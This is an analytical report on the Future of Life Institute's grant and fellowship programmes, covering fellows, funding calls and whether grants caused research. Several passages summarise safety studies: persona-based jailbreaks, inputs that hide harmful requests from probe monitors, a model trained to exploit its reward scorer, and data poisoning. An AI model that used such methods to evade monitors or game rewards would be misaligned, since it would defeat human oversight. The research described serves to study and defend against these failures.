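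FLI at first offered the doctoral fellowship only to people starting a PhD in 2022, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI noted in September 2021. It soon admitted existing students too, but only those who would not otherwise have funding for existential safety research. FLI reimbursed shortlisted applicants for the cost of applying to up to five PhD programmes and invited them to a session on where they might work.

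Postdoctoral applicants need a mentor, usually a professor, who promises in writing to support their research on existential safety. *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI* says the mentor must also arrange an office and make sure the fellow is "welcomed and integrated into the local research community". This is sensible, because a fellow with money but no colleagues who care about the subject could easily drift away from it.

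### The classes

Almost 100 people applied for the first class. According to Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, a panel of 25 outside academics chose eight doctoral fellows and one postdoctoral fellow. About one applicant in 11 therefore succeeded, a smaller share than in 2015 but a larger one than in 2018. Later classes were much smaller:

| Class | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
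|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8: Usman Anwar, Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan, Johannes Treutlein | 1: Nisan Stiennon |
| 2023 | 3: Yawen Duan, Caspar Oesterheld, Kayo Yin | 1: Peter Park |
| 2024 | 2: Luke Bailey, Angira Sharma | 2: Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Nandi Schoots |
| 2025 | 2: Samyak Jain, Jared Moore | None |
| 2026 | None listed | None listed |

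The latest call closed on 21 November 2025 for doctoral students and on 5 January 2026 for postdoctoral researchers, but FLI has listed no winners from it. The doctoral stipend was $40,000, the same as in 2021 despite several years of inflation.

If all 19 fellows complete their terms, their stipends and research funds will cost about $4.8 million before tuition, less than a fifth of the $25 million. FLI and Open Philanthropy split the cost equally for the 2022 fellows who also won Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship. Open Philanthropy calls them postdoctoral fellows, almost certainly by mistake, since FLI had only one postdoctoral fellow that year and Open Philanthropy's programme was for doctoral students. FLI now runs the fellowships with the Beneficial AI Foundation, a related nonprofit that shares some of its costs.

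### The pledge about AI companies

Anyone who accepts a fellowship must now pledge to give half of their gross pay to charity if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing, "even on a safety team". Share options and bonuses count as pay, and both the fellow and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) must accept the charity. The pledge covers companies that are racing to build AGI or superintelligence without pushing for strong, binding regulation, and FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

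A former fellow with a salary of $300,000 and $200,000 a year in shares would have to give away $250,000 a year. The wording sets no end date for the donations, but a fellow who waited just over two years before taking the job would owe nothing. The pledge therefore gives fellows a strong reason to spend those two years elsewhere, perhaps in a university or government institute.

FLI says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". The concern is reasonable, because students who hope for a very well-paid job at an AI company may hesitate to criticise it. But these companies have the most capable models and employ many of the people who study them, so the pledge may deter some of the strongest applicants.

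Jones did not mention the pledge when he described the terms in 2022, and xAI did not exist until 2023, so FLI probably added the pledge after choosing the first class. It may help explain why the later classes were smaller, though FLI has not said why they were.

### Jenner: planning inside a chess network

Jenner proposed to develop principled ways of aligning even very powerful AI with human values. His best-known work as a doctoral student at Berkeley, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), is instead about how a network reaches its decisions. Stuart Russell was a co-author.

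Chess programs traditionally look ahead by checking huge numbers of possible moves. The neural network in the program Leela Chess Zero can suggest a good move without any such search, and Jenner and colleagues studied whether it had learned to look ahead internally. They trained a *probe*, a simple program that reads the network's internal activity, to predict the best move two turns ahead. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time in positions where Leela's output pointed to a single best line of play.

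A probe can pick up information that a network contains but never uses. The team therefore also altered the network's activity and found that changes linked to the squares of future moves had an unusually strong effect on its choice. Together, these results are good evidence of planning. They matter for safety because a system that can plan internally might also plan to deceive people without writing anything down. The same method would be harder to apply to chatbots, because an ordinary request has a clear best answer less often than a chess position has a clear best move.

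By 2025 Jenner was publishing with safety researchers at Google DeepMind.

### Casper and Bailey: attacks on language models

Casper went to MIT to work on interpretable and robust AI. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), he and his colleagues had one language model write prompts that got another to play a character who would help with harmful requests. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave harmful answers 0.23 per cent of the time without the character and 42.5 per cent of the time with it. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave harmful answers to the same prompts 61 per cent of the time. Those models are now out of date, but the experiment showed that an attacker could automate work that people had done by hand.

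Casper also led a 2023 review of learning from human feedback, the method that Paul Christiano helped develop after his FLI grant. Its 32 authors included two other fellows, Anwar and Chen, and Dorsa Sadigh, who won a grant in 2018. The review separated problems that better techniques might solve from limits of the method itself. One limit is that a single reward function cannot represent people who disagree about what they want.

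Bailey, a doctoral student at Stanford, joined Casper and Jenner on *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024). Some developers use probes, which read a model's internal activity, to detect harmful requests. Bailey and colleagues designed inputs that made a model give harmful answers while this activity looked normal. In one test, the share of attacks that a probe caught fell from 100 per cent to zero, and the attacks still succeeded 90 per cent of the time. A probe can therefore be useful for research, as it was for Jenner, but a poor defence against someone trying to fool it.

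Three fellows worked on this paper, a sign that they had formed a community, as FLI hoped. But the field is small, and they could easily have met without FLI's workshops.

### Treutlein: looking for a hidden objective

Treutlein planned to study whether trained systems keep the right objective in new conditions, and whether they might develop objectives of their own. He later helped lead *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) at Anthropic, one of the companies named in FLI's pledge.

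The researchers deliberately trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. For instance, the model learned that this system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers.

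This counts against FLI's view that safety work at such a company is a net negative, because the study needed access that outsiders rarely get. FLI could reply that companies should give independent researchers the same access. The researchers had also planted the problem themselves, and a model that developed a hidden objective by accident might be harder to investigate.

### Jin: a lake with five fishers

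Jin's proposal was the furthest from existential safety as FLI defines it. She wanted to use language technology for social good and to connect it with the study of cause and effect. One of her later projects, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), was much closer to Andrew Critch's concern that many AI systems could cause harm together.

In one version, five simulated fishers, each controlled by a language model, share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Every month they talk and decide how much to catch, and then the remaining stock doubles, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes. If each catches 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes are left and the stock returns to 100. If each catches 12, the stock recovers to only 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, which is too little for everyone to catch 12 again.

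Most of the models emptied the lake or destroyed one of the other shared resources in the study. Even the best model kept a resource going for the full 12 months in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The models did significantly better when the researchers had them consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This remedy is easy to apply, though it may not work as well on models trained to compete.

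Jin is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and is the only doctoral fellow for whom FLI lists a later job. Papers from her and her laboratory make up 11 of the 15 results FLI lists for the doctoral programme. One of them is about how content moderation differs between countries, a topic with little obvious connection to human extinction.

### What FLI can steer

A project grant ties the money to a plan, at least loosely, while a fellowship gives FLI less control over the work, as Jenner's move into interpretability shows. The looser control is probably an advantage in a fast-changing field. The first fellows wrote their proposals a year before ChatGPT appeared, and if they had been required to follow those plans until 2027, they would have missed much of the most important work on language models.

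A supervisor can influence a student's research at least as much as the funder. FLI's doctoral fellows chose a small group of universities, and six of the 15 fellows were at Berkeley. Several had supervisors connected with FLI's earlier rounds. Jenner and Treutlein worked with Russell, and Oesterheld worked with Vincent Conitzer, who won a 2015 grant for research on machine ethics. Casper's supervisor was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the main paper from Russell's 2015 project. Anwar's was David Krueger, who had helped introduce the idea of existential safety.

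FLI had to wait longer for results from fellowships than from projects. Doctoral fellows who started in 2022 will normally finish in 2027, so FLI paused the programme before most of its first class could have completed five years. It now says fellows have made "a deep and lasting impact", but it has published little evidence for this. Its results page for doctoral fellows includes work by only five of the 15 and omits Jenner's chess paper, so it understates what they have done. For the postdoctoral fellows, FLI says there are "No results to show yet", although Stiennon's three years should have ended in 2025.

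### Whether the fellows already meant to do this work

Most of the fellows whose earlier careers are easy to trace were already working on AI safety. Stiennon was first author on a well-known 2020 OpenAI paper about using human feedback to train language models to summarise text. Casper had been using attacks on neural networks to interpret them since 2021. Pan published a study in early 2022 of what happens when AI systems learn from badly specified rewards. Jin's *When to Make Exceptions*, one of the papers FLI lists as a result of the fellowships, was written for a 2022 conference whose submission deadline had passed before FLI announced the fellows.

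Good computer science departments also usually find money for the doctoral students they admit, often by having them teach or work on a professor's grant. Most of the fellows would therefore probably still have done doctorates without FLI. The cost-sharing is even stronger evidence of this, because Open Philanthropy had chosen some of the same people for its own fellowship and could have paid their full costs.

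The fellowships may have mattered more for what students could work on. A student who depends on a professor's robotics grant may have to study robots, but five years of independent funding lets the student refuse. FLI's best attempt to find such cases was its requirement that existing PhD students have no other funding for existential safety research. It did not require this of new students, who could hardly have known what funding they would get.

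Jin's career is the best evidence for a larger effect. Her original subject was only loosely related to existential safety, and she now trains her own students. She also helped recruit applicants for the next class, and she and Chen wrote a post strongly recommending the fellowship to anyone who thought it suited them.

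## Calls of the 2020s beyond technical AI safety

While the Buterin fellowships paid for technical research, FLI also began to fund work on war, government, corporate power and public opinion. Between 2022 and 2026 it issued six calls for proposals outside technical AI safety and opened a fellowship on US-China relations. The dates in the table are application deadlines.

| Deadline | Subject | Sum | What FLI wanted | What it excluded or discouraged | Winners |
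|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Nuclear war | At least $3 million | Research on the consequences | Work on mitigation | 10 |
| April 2024 | AI and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals | $150,000 | AI's effect on one goal so far, and a projection to 2030 | Goals other than poverty, health, energy and climate | 10 |
| April 2024 | Global institutions | $90,000 | Designs for governing AGI | No subject named | 6 |
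| October 2024 | Concentration of power | Up to $4 million | Ways to reduce it | Projects that dismissed AI's risks or were not about AI | 13 |
| February 2025 | Public engagement | Up to $5 million | Education and grassroots organising | General support, very partisan projects | 14 listed |
| November 2025 (latest) | US-China AI governance | Per fellow: tuition, a $40,000 annual stipend in the US, UK and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund | Doctoral research on reducing risk | Current students with other funding for it | 5 |
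| February 2026 | Religious projects | Up to $1.5 million | Education, outreach and moral "red lines" | Lobbying, support for candidates | 16 |

FLI offered about $13.7 million through the six calls, while its 2015 and 2018 competitions awarded at most $8.7 million. Nearly half of the $13.7 million was for engaging the public and religious groups. FLI also runs the Digital Media Accelerator, which pays people with an existing audience to make videos, podcasts and newsletters about AI. Granted AI lists human extinction and the power of large technology companies among its topics.

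### Nuclear war

In August 2022 FLI gave an award to eight people for discovering and publicizing the risk of nuclear winter, in which soot from fires after a nuclear attack rises into the upper atmosphere, blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests around the world. The next month it announced a call for research on the effects of nuclear war. FLI's *Nuclear War Research* told reviewers to rank proposals by impact per dollar, as in 2015.

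Most of the winners modelled climate, fires or crops. One team had already estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, but it had used only one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model. It now planned to use several climate and crop models and to allow for farmers switching crops, which could lower the estimate. Another team suspected that crop models were too optimistic, because scientists had built them to study warming and drought, and they handled frost and waterlogged soil badly. Other researchers would use a British climate model to check the earlier, coarser simulations.

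### AI and the Sustainable Development Goals

AI companies often justify building more powerful systems by saying that AI will cure diseases or end poverty. The Future of Life Institute's *Call for proposals evaluating the impact of AI* asked what AI had done toward such goals so far. If existing models were good enough, it would make sense to apply them rather than race to build stronger ones, and if the main obstacles were political, stronger models might not help much.

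FLI received more than 100 proposals, mostly from the Global South. Four of the ten winning projects were about health, three about poverty and three about climate, but none was mainly about energy. Seven of the winners worked in Africa, India or Colombia. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) recommended that funders of such work balance technical skill with an understanding of local conditions. FLI did not list local knowledge among its criteria, but its choice of winners partly matched this recommendation.

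A team in Bogotá planned to work out which Colombian occupations were most exposed to AI, follow them from 2018 to 2023 and estimate the effect on household incomes. Nicholas Ngepah of the African Institute for Inclusive Growth planned to compare AI's effect on deaths in childbirth across countries from 2000 to 2022. That effect is hard to measure because countries that adopt AI early also tend to be richer and have better hospitals. Each project received $15,000 and had a few months to produce a paper of about ten pages, so the results are unlikely to settle such questions.

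### The US-China fellowships

The governance fellowship offers much the same support as FLI's technical PhD fellowship. According to the Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, fellows study how to reduce the risks of competition between the two countries, including the danger that each neglects safety to stay ahead. A thesis on how the United States could win that competition would therefore not fit the fellowship.

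FLI suggested studying why some technologies are easier to control by treaty than others. Inspectors can count missiles, for example, but an AI model that plans deliveries for a supermarket might also plan them for an army. Ruofei Wang, John Ferguson and Kayla Blomquist won fellowships for 2025, and Kristy Loke and Oskar Galeev for 2026. Four are at European universities and one is at Johns Hopkins in the United States. None is at a Chinese university, which is a weakness in a programme about cooperation with China. FLI has paused this fellowship along with the others.

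### Who controls AI

FLI's call on the concentration of power was based on the idea that AI could give the same small group wealth, control of information and political authority. FLI's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes governments that watch everyone, companies more powerful than elected governments, and AI systems that take power for themselves. The last case connects the subject to FLI's older concern about loss of control.

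FLI doubted that open models, which anyone can download and run, would be enough to remedy concentrated power, as many people propose. Technology companies had grown enormous even though most of their core products had open alternatives, and the organisations with the most resources often gain the most from open software. FLI therefore discouraged projects that treated wider access to AI as the same thing as democratic control. It also discouraged projects that only repeated existing remedies for concentrated power, or that would hand power to AI systems. It suggested subjects such as publicly controlled AI, AI assistants loyal to their users, and new ways to share income if machines replaced most workers.

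The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports in *OpenMined Foundation* that it granted the foundation $1,661,750, more than three times the top of the range it had told applicants to expect. If FLI kept to its $4 million limit, the other 12 winners received less than $200,000 each on average.

OpenMined builds software that lets others use an owner's data without getting a copy. Today, an AI company that has copied a newspaper's archive no longer needs the newspaper. Under OpenMined's plan, the newspaper would keep the archive on its own computers, answer questions from AI systems, and charge for each answer. It could also refuse some uses or stop answering altogether.

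This would give data owners some bargaining power, but only over material that companies have not already copied. If three AI companies send nearly all the questions, they can probably still push the price down, because each newspaper needs them more than they need any one newspaper.

Developers train open models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads one can remove the refusals with a little more training. The Center for AI Safety planned to issue its own call for research on safeguards that resist such tampering. If removing a safeguard cost $1 million instead of $100, for instance, most individuals could not afford it, though a government could. Better safeguards would let developers share models more widely at less risk, which fits FLI's view that openness has to be safe to be useful.

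Another grant concerned competition law. The Institute for Security and Technology, working with the Institute for Law & AI, planned to write a framework for deciding when American regulators who want to break up a large AI company should accept the company's argument that the country needs it intact to keep up with China. The project comes close to the existing remedies that FLI had discouraged, but the framework could matter a great deal if AI companies become important to national defence.

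FLI has published summaries of nine of the 13 projects, all of them plans rather than results.

### Designs for governing AGI

In February 2024 FLI also asked for designs for global institutions and divided the subject by how many AGI projects the world would allow. *Realising Aspirational Futures* (Jones, 2024) defined AGI as a system that outperforms human experts at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The full call, which Granted AI reproduces, was stricter, requiring a system to outperform every human. An institution enforcing a ban would need to choose between the two definitions, since a system could easily meet the first years before the second.

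The reasoning in the call runs as follows:

- **No AGI projects.** If nobody can show that an AGI would stay under control, nobody should run one. Countries then need a way to detect cheating.
- **One project.** Even a perfectly obedient AGI would give its owner so much power that rival states might attack to stop it. The great powers would therefore have to build it together, or a global institution would have to take control of it as soon as it existed.
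- **Several projects.** The institution would have to maintain a balance of power between them while limiting the risks of each.

Applicants could choose one case or propose something flexible. FLI also asked practical questions, such as whether Vanuatu should have as many votes as Japan.

The six winners disagreed about how many AGIs there should be. José Villalobos Ruiz of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a treaty banning misaligned AGI. Joshua Tan of Oxford preferred that a network of publicly funded laboratories build several safe AGIs. Justin Bullock of the University of Washington proposed a partnership between governments and leading companies. Katharina Zuegel of the Forum on Information and Democracy proposed a certificate modelled on the one for Fair Trade coffee.

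Joel Christoph of the European University Institute proposed an International AI Governance Organization that would halt all AGI development until its members could safely begin a single joint project. It might then absorb companies such as OpenAI, punish states or firms that carried on alone, and share the benefits among all members. The leading AI powers would have guaranteed seats on its council. That gives them a reason to join, but it would also make the rules hard to enforce against the countries most able to break them.

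Haydn Belfield of Cambridge addressed enforcement more directly by proposing an agency to monitor large-scale computing and a shared laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, to train the most advanced models. Under his proposal, only countries that accepted verifiable safety rules could import large numbers of advanced chips. If a leading model requires 100,000 chips, a country that can make 5,000 a year would need 20 years to make enough on its own, which gives it a strong reason to accept inspections. If it learned to make 50,000 a year, it would need only two years, and the agency would lose most of its leverage over that country.

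The paper Belfield delivered, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), proposes four institutions instead of two. It starts with national rules, under which companies might need approval in advance and data centres would report how customers used them. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor these rules. The shared laboratory became a partnership between companies and governments led by the United States and its allies.

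An alliance is much easier to form than a worldwide project. But FLI had warned that other powers would see a single AGI controlled by one owner as a threat to their existence, and China might well see an American-led project that way. Belfield answers that access to chips would persuade countries to join, and that governments could be confident that development would be secure and the benefits shared. This argument is more convincing for countries that cannot make advanced chips than for China.

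Villalobos also changed his plan. He and Matthijs Maas wrote about a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves most detailed duties to later agreements. Governments would find this easier to sign than a ban, though it would do less at first.

The designs all built on earlier work. FLI told applicants that it was "by no means creating a new field", and *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from Villalobos's institute, covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Political conditions have become less favourable to some of the designs. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, but Brookings, an American think tank, described Chinese ambitions to build an alternative structure. Bullock's agency looks especially difficult to set up because it needs the United States, the European Union and China to lead it together.

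### From technical failures to social outcomes

In 2015 FLI's technical headings named ways a system could fail. A verification team could succeed by producing a proof that other computer scientists could check. The call on power named a social outcome and let applicants choose the means, so software engineers competed with lawyers and investigative journalists. Their success is much harder to judge, because if the AI industry becomes less concentrated by 2030, the cause may be new competitors or a court ruling rather than the funded work.

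In its calls on institutions and development goals, FLI paid for a finished paper, which is closer to commissioning a report than supporting a research programme. Winners received a flat $15,000 to spend as they liked, about a tenth of an average project grant in 2015, and had until 13 September 2024 to deliver. FLI could easily check that a design for an international agency had arrived, but nobody could test the design without building the agency.

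Small fees also attracted many applicants. Future of Life Institute (2024) counted 130 entrants from 39 countries across the two calls, though the six institutional designs together cost only about a twentieth of OpenMined's grant.

By 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was funding efforts to change people's behaviour. Its call *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* explained that legislators underestimated public concern about AI and so felt little pressure to act. FLI preferred applicants who employed professional organisers, and its examples of suitable projects included large protests. The winners planned to mobilise trade unions in Germany and Greece, organise parents, and build support for an international moratorium on scaling up AI.

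The next call, the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, applied this approach to religion. FLI required every applicant to propose moral limits that AI developers must not cross, and gave priority to projects that could show an effect within a year. One winner, a network of about 350 Christian churches in more than 120 countries, planned to agree on a set of limits. Others planned a declaration by Islamic scholars and a consensus statement drawing on Hinduism. These projects could influence a great many people, but FLI chose them for their likely effect on public debate, so it makes little sense to judge them as research.

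### Can a campaigner fund research fairly?

FLI campaigns on many of the subjects it funds. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI. Akhil (2022) reported in the *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* that FLI had pressed for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose systems. In June 2026, FLI offered facts about AI to the delegations at the UN dialogue (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

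An organisation like this may end up with research that supports its views even if every researcher is honest. Suppose ten equally careful teams study a ban on AGI, and six conclude that it would do more harm than good. If the organisation funded only the four that favour a ban, its readers will see four studies that all agree.

Some of FLI's calls risk this problem. Applicants for the engagement grants had to compare their plans with FLI's published position on AI. In the power call, FLI advised against proposals that dismissed the rapid growth of AI's abilities or the need to make advanced AI safe. The point about abilities does little harm, since the growth is a plain fact, but the advice could also deter a researcher who thinks safety arguments help large companies keep out competitors. In the institutions call, FLI's examples of promising work included its own proposal for an international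 agency.

The nuclear call also had a political purpose. Akhil wrote that FLI wanted "new science and advocacy" to compel policymakers to reduce the risk of war. FLI had just honoured the people who discovered nuclear winter, so a finding that it would be mild would have been awkward.

FLI justified its call on the development goals partly by noting that self-interest can lead AI researchers and companies to publish positive results. But FLI also has an interest in the results, because evidence that modest AI systems are enough would support its case against building AGI. It later wrote that the papers showed that the most important projects for solving human problems still lacked recognition and funding. Ten short papers, chosen from applicants who already wanted to study AI's effects on these goals, are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

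One of FLI's safeguards is that outside experts review proposals in confidence, but the public therefore cannot check whether the reviewers share FLI's opinions. The $15,000 grants were not renewable, so their winners had little financial reason to please FLI. Recipients of larger grants have more reason to, because FLI pays them a year at a time and decides whether to continue.

Of the work funded under these calls, journalism most needs protection from FLI's influence. One grant from the call on power concentration went to CalMatters and The Markup, two American news organisations, partly to track AI companies' lobbying and political donations. FLI also lobbies on AI, but the project summary mentions only the companies. FLI states in its *2025 Grants* that it has no editorial control over "Unmasking AI", a separate reporting project on the industry. FLI could easily make the same promise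 to every journalist and researcher it funds.

The results so far are fairly reassuring. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, has argued against developing AGI, yet FLI paid Christoph to design an institution that would build one and Tan to argue for several. Some of the nuclear research it funded could also have undermined earlier findings that FLI had publicised. The engagement and religious calls leave grantees less room to disagree with FLI, but they are openly for advocacy. The greater danger is that readers will mistake campaign material for independent research. FLI could reduce this risk by labelling the two more clearly.

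### Gaps left by other funders

Campaigning funders also arguably pay for work that others avoid. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* did not accept proposals for education or advocacy. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophe, which would have ruled out most of the papers on maternal health and poverty. According to Granted AI, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, closed that call in January 2026 and reassigned staff to find projects themselves. An unknown researcher with a design for a new treaty may therefore have few places to apply.

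The argument is weaker for some of FLI's other subjects, which other funders have also supported. Open Philanthropy funded research on nuclear winter by Alan Robock and Brian Toon, two of the scientists FLI honoured in 2022. It also recommended $6 million for OpenMined to develop software that lets outsiders examine AI systems without exposing private data or trade secrets. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a group of foundations that supports work on AI's effects on democracy, workers, journalism and education.

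Religious outreach is probably the clearest funding gap. Few funders of AI research would pay to teach pastors and rabbis about AI, and few religious charities would know which AI risks to cover. A funder without strong views on AI would have had little reason to start such a programme.

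## Which work owed its existence to the grants: the cases compared

A gap left by other funders is one sign that a grant made a difference. It is rarely enough, because researchers can do a great deal of work on savings, fellowships and money meant for something else. Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a grant called a piece of research into being:

- The researcher took up a new topic.
- No other funder was likely to pay for it.
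- The resulting papers acknowledge the grant.
- The research continued after the money ended.

A researcher's move to a new topic is the best evidence that the work depended on a grant, because it shows a change in what the researcher did. An acknowledgement is much weaker evidence, since it proves only that the money reached someone on the team. A missing acknowledgement proves even less. For example, FLI counts Steinhardt and Liang's paper on measuring errors without correct answers among the results of its 2015 round, but the preprint has no acknowledgements.

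If another funder takes over a line of research, the first grant may have given it its start, but the new funder might have paid for it from the beginning if there had been no grant.

A grant usually only makes a project more likely to happen. If a $200,000 project has a 70 per cent chance of being funded elsewhere, a grant adds $60,000 to its expected funding. The other $140,000 in effect goes to whatever the alternative funder supports instead, which may have nothing to do with safety.

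### Six lines of research

The table applies the tests to five projects from 2015 and one from 2018.

| Project | New topic? | Other likely funders? | Funders acknowledged | Continued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell: learning preferences through cooperation | Partly | Yes | FLI, DARPA, the National Science Foundation and others | Yes, with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Evans: preferences of people who make mistakes | Probably not | For his co-authors | FLI, DARPA and the US Office of Naval Research | Yes, in a new direction, with a second FLI grant |
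| Christiano: human oversight | Probably not | Yes, AI companies | FLI in 2016, but not in 2017 | Yes, at OpenAI |
| Liang: learning systems that fail safely | Partly | Yes | FLI, Open Philanthropy and others | Yes, with money from Open Philanthropy |
| MIRI: logical induction | No | Private donors | FLI only | Yes, MIRI kept technical research as its priority until 2024 |
| Han: races to build AI | Possibly | Unclear | FLI and at least eight others | Unclear, as the 2020 paper fell within the grant period |

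No project clearly passes all four tests. The table covers some of the best-known projects, so it probably makes continuation look more common than it was.

MIRI might have developed logical induction without FLI's grant. It had put reasoning about unproved mathematics on its agenda in 2014, before the competition existed, and it had its own donors. The grant may simply have let it work faster or with more people. Judged by acknowledgements alone, logical induction would still be the clearest product of the grants, because Garrabrant and colleagues named no other funder. The project also fitted FLI's wish to complement conventional funding, since a government agency would probably not have paid for such work.

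Russell's project looks like the opposite case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged funding from DARPA and the National Science Foundation, two agencies that FLI had expected to be a poor fit for its winners. However, some of the DARPA money came from a programme called "Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery", and the National Science Foundation money came from a student fellowship. Neither sounds like a grant for value alignment. FLI may therefore have been one of the few funders that deliberately paid for work on value alignment, rather than for the people who happened to be doing it. The group was still developing the method in 2018, when Malik and colleagues published their faster algorithm.

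Evans and colleagues stated more precisely which funders supported which authors. FLI supported all three, DARPA supported two and the Office of Naval Research supported one. FLI was the only funder they named for Evans, which strengthens the case that he needed the grant. But the paper appeared in December 2015, about three months after the projects could begin, so the team had almost certainly started it earlier.

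The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) list of publications includes nothing by Christiano, but his grant seems to have achieved more than that suggests. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) states that the grant supported Christiano, and that he did only a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor and at OpenAI. FLI therefore appears to have paid for most of his work on one of the field's most influential papers.

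The following year, Christiano and his colleagues thanked OpenAI and DeepMind, but not FLI, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). The experiments were cheap. For one Atari game, the team estimated that 5,000 human judgments cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing cost about $25. Even a small grant would have covered many such runs, but it could not have paid for a team of experienced researchers at two leading laboratories.

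Liang's group did take up a subject that his proposal had not mentioned. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), he, Steinhardt and Pang Wei Koh studied attackers who add false examples to a system's training data. In one test, adding false reviews equal to 3 per cent of a collection of 25,000 raised the system's error rate from 12 to 23 per cent, even though the false reviews had to get past a filter. The team also calculated the most damage that any attack of this kind could do to certain simple systems. This is more reassuring than testing a few attacks, since someone may later find a stronger one.

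This shift suggests that flexible money can lead to new research, but FLI cannot take all the credit because the team also had money from Open Philanthropy, and Steinhardt had fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and the National Science Foundation. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), in which Steinhardt and Koh returned to the subject, acknowledges Open Philanthropy but not FLI.

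Han's project is the one most likely to have been prompted by an FLI category, because FLI's 2018 list of topics included races to build AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the grant supported four of the team. They and a fifth colleague also had money from Portuguese, Belgian and European public funders, among others. Much of that money supported individuals or broad programmes, so the team could probably have kept working without FLI, though perhaps on something other than AI races.

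### Open Philanthropy's assessment

The fullest attempt to judge the whole 2015 round came from Open Philanthropy, a year and a half after the projects began. It named few projects, to avoid damaging anyone's reputation, but it did give numbers:

- Four projects seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the round.
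- Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy thought it somewhat likely that they would have pursued similar projects anyway.
- Six were the policy and strategy projects about which it had doubts.
- Two paid for training programmes that Open Philanthropy later funded directly.

These groups cover 29 of the 37 projects, or fewer if the groups overlap, so Open Philanthropy gave no specific verdict on at least eight.

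It judged only nine projects, about a quarter of the awards, unlikely to have happened without the grants. The true number could be much higher, because it gave no opinion on whether the four best projects had depended on them. It also rated the eight projects in effective altruism "somewhat likely" to have gone ahead anyway. If that meant a 60 per cent chance for each, about three of them would have depended on FLI.

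Open Philanthropy also repeated FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that the winners had organised or attended. But FLI's list of 43 publications includes at least five technical reports, working papers and preprints, one of them from 2013. Its list of talks and events includes TEDx talks and Davos panels, and three of the talks are dated before FLI announced the awards. The totals show that the winners were active, but most of them were already busy researchers.

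The assessors were not neutral. Daniel Dewey, who made several of the judgments, had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, and FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication. Dewey had low confidence in his judgments because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. Still, the assessment reads as candid. Howie Lempel, who had represented Open Philanthropy during the round, thought its involvement had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

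Open Philanthropy also became less certain about the effect of its own $1,186,000. In its August 2015 explanation, published by GiveWell, it said the extra projects were "very unlikely" to have otherwise received money from the round. It later acknowledged that FLI might have funded some of these eight or so projects anyway by cutting other budgets. After a year, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This was a respectable result for projects that had nearly missed out, but Open Philanthropy gave no comparable figure for the other 29.

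### Old research under a new name

The round made Open Philanthropy somewhat more worried that researchers would submit proposals that were about AI safety in name only, and would carry on with their existing work instead of trying to find or solve open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable.

FLI's rule against "fishing for money" covered renewals as well as new grants, but its yearly check was better at catching departures from the original plan. *An International Request for Proposals* required winners to show that their research was progressing and remained "consistent with the spirit of the original proposal." A researcher who had relabelled an old project and then carried it out as planned would pass easily, while one who turned to a more important problem halfway through might have more to explain.

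Publication lists do not settle the question either. One paper that FLI lists from Russell's project is about Monte Carlo tree search, a general method of planning ahead. Better planning could help almost any AI system, so the paper looks close to the capability research that FLI had excluded. Another listed paper is about privacy when a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. David Parkes's proposal had promised work on this problem as part of his plan for coordinating many AI systems, but the paper on its own looks even further from AI safety than the first. An outsider who judged by titles would probably suspect the wrong projects as often as the right ones.

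A better test would be to ask applicants what they would do differently if they won. FLI asked a similar question, how the project fitted into the applicant's present research, but applicants could answer it by stressing either continuity or change.

The Future of Life Institute kept the rule for its second round but stopped requiring applicants to list earlier publications on their proposed topic, because it wanted to encourage people to enter areas where they had not had opportunities before. Reviewers still considered how well qualified the team was for the topic, though, and few of the 2018 winners seem to have been newcomers to their subjects.

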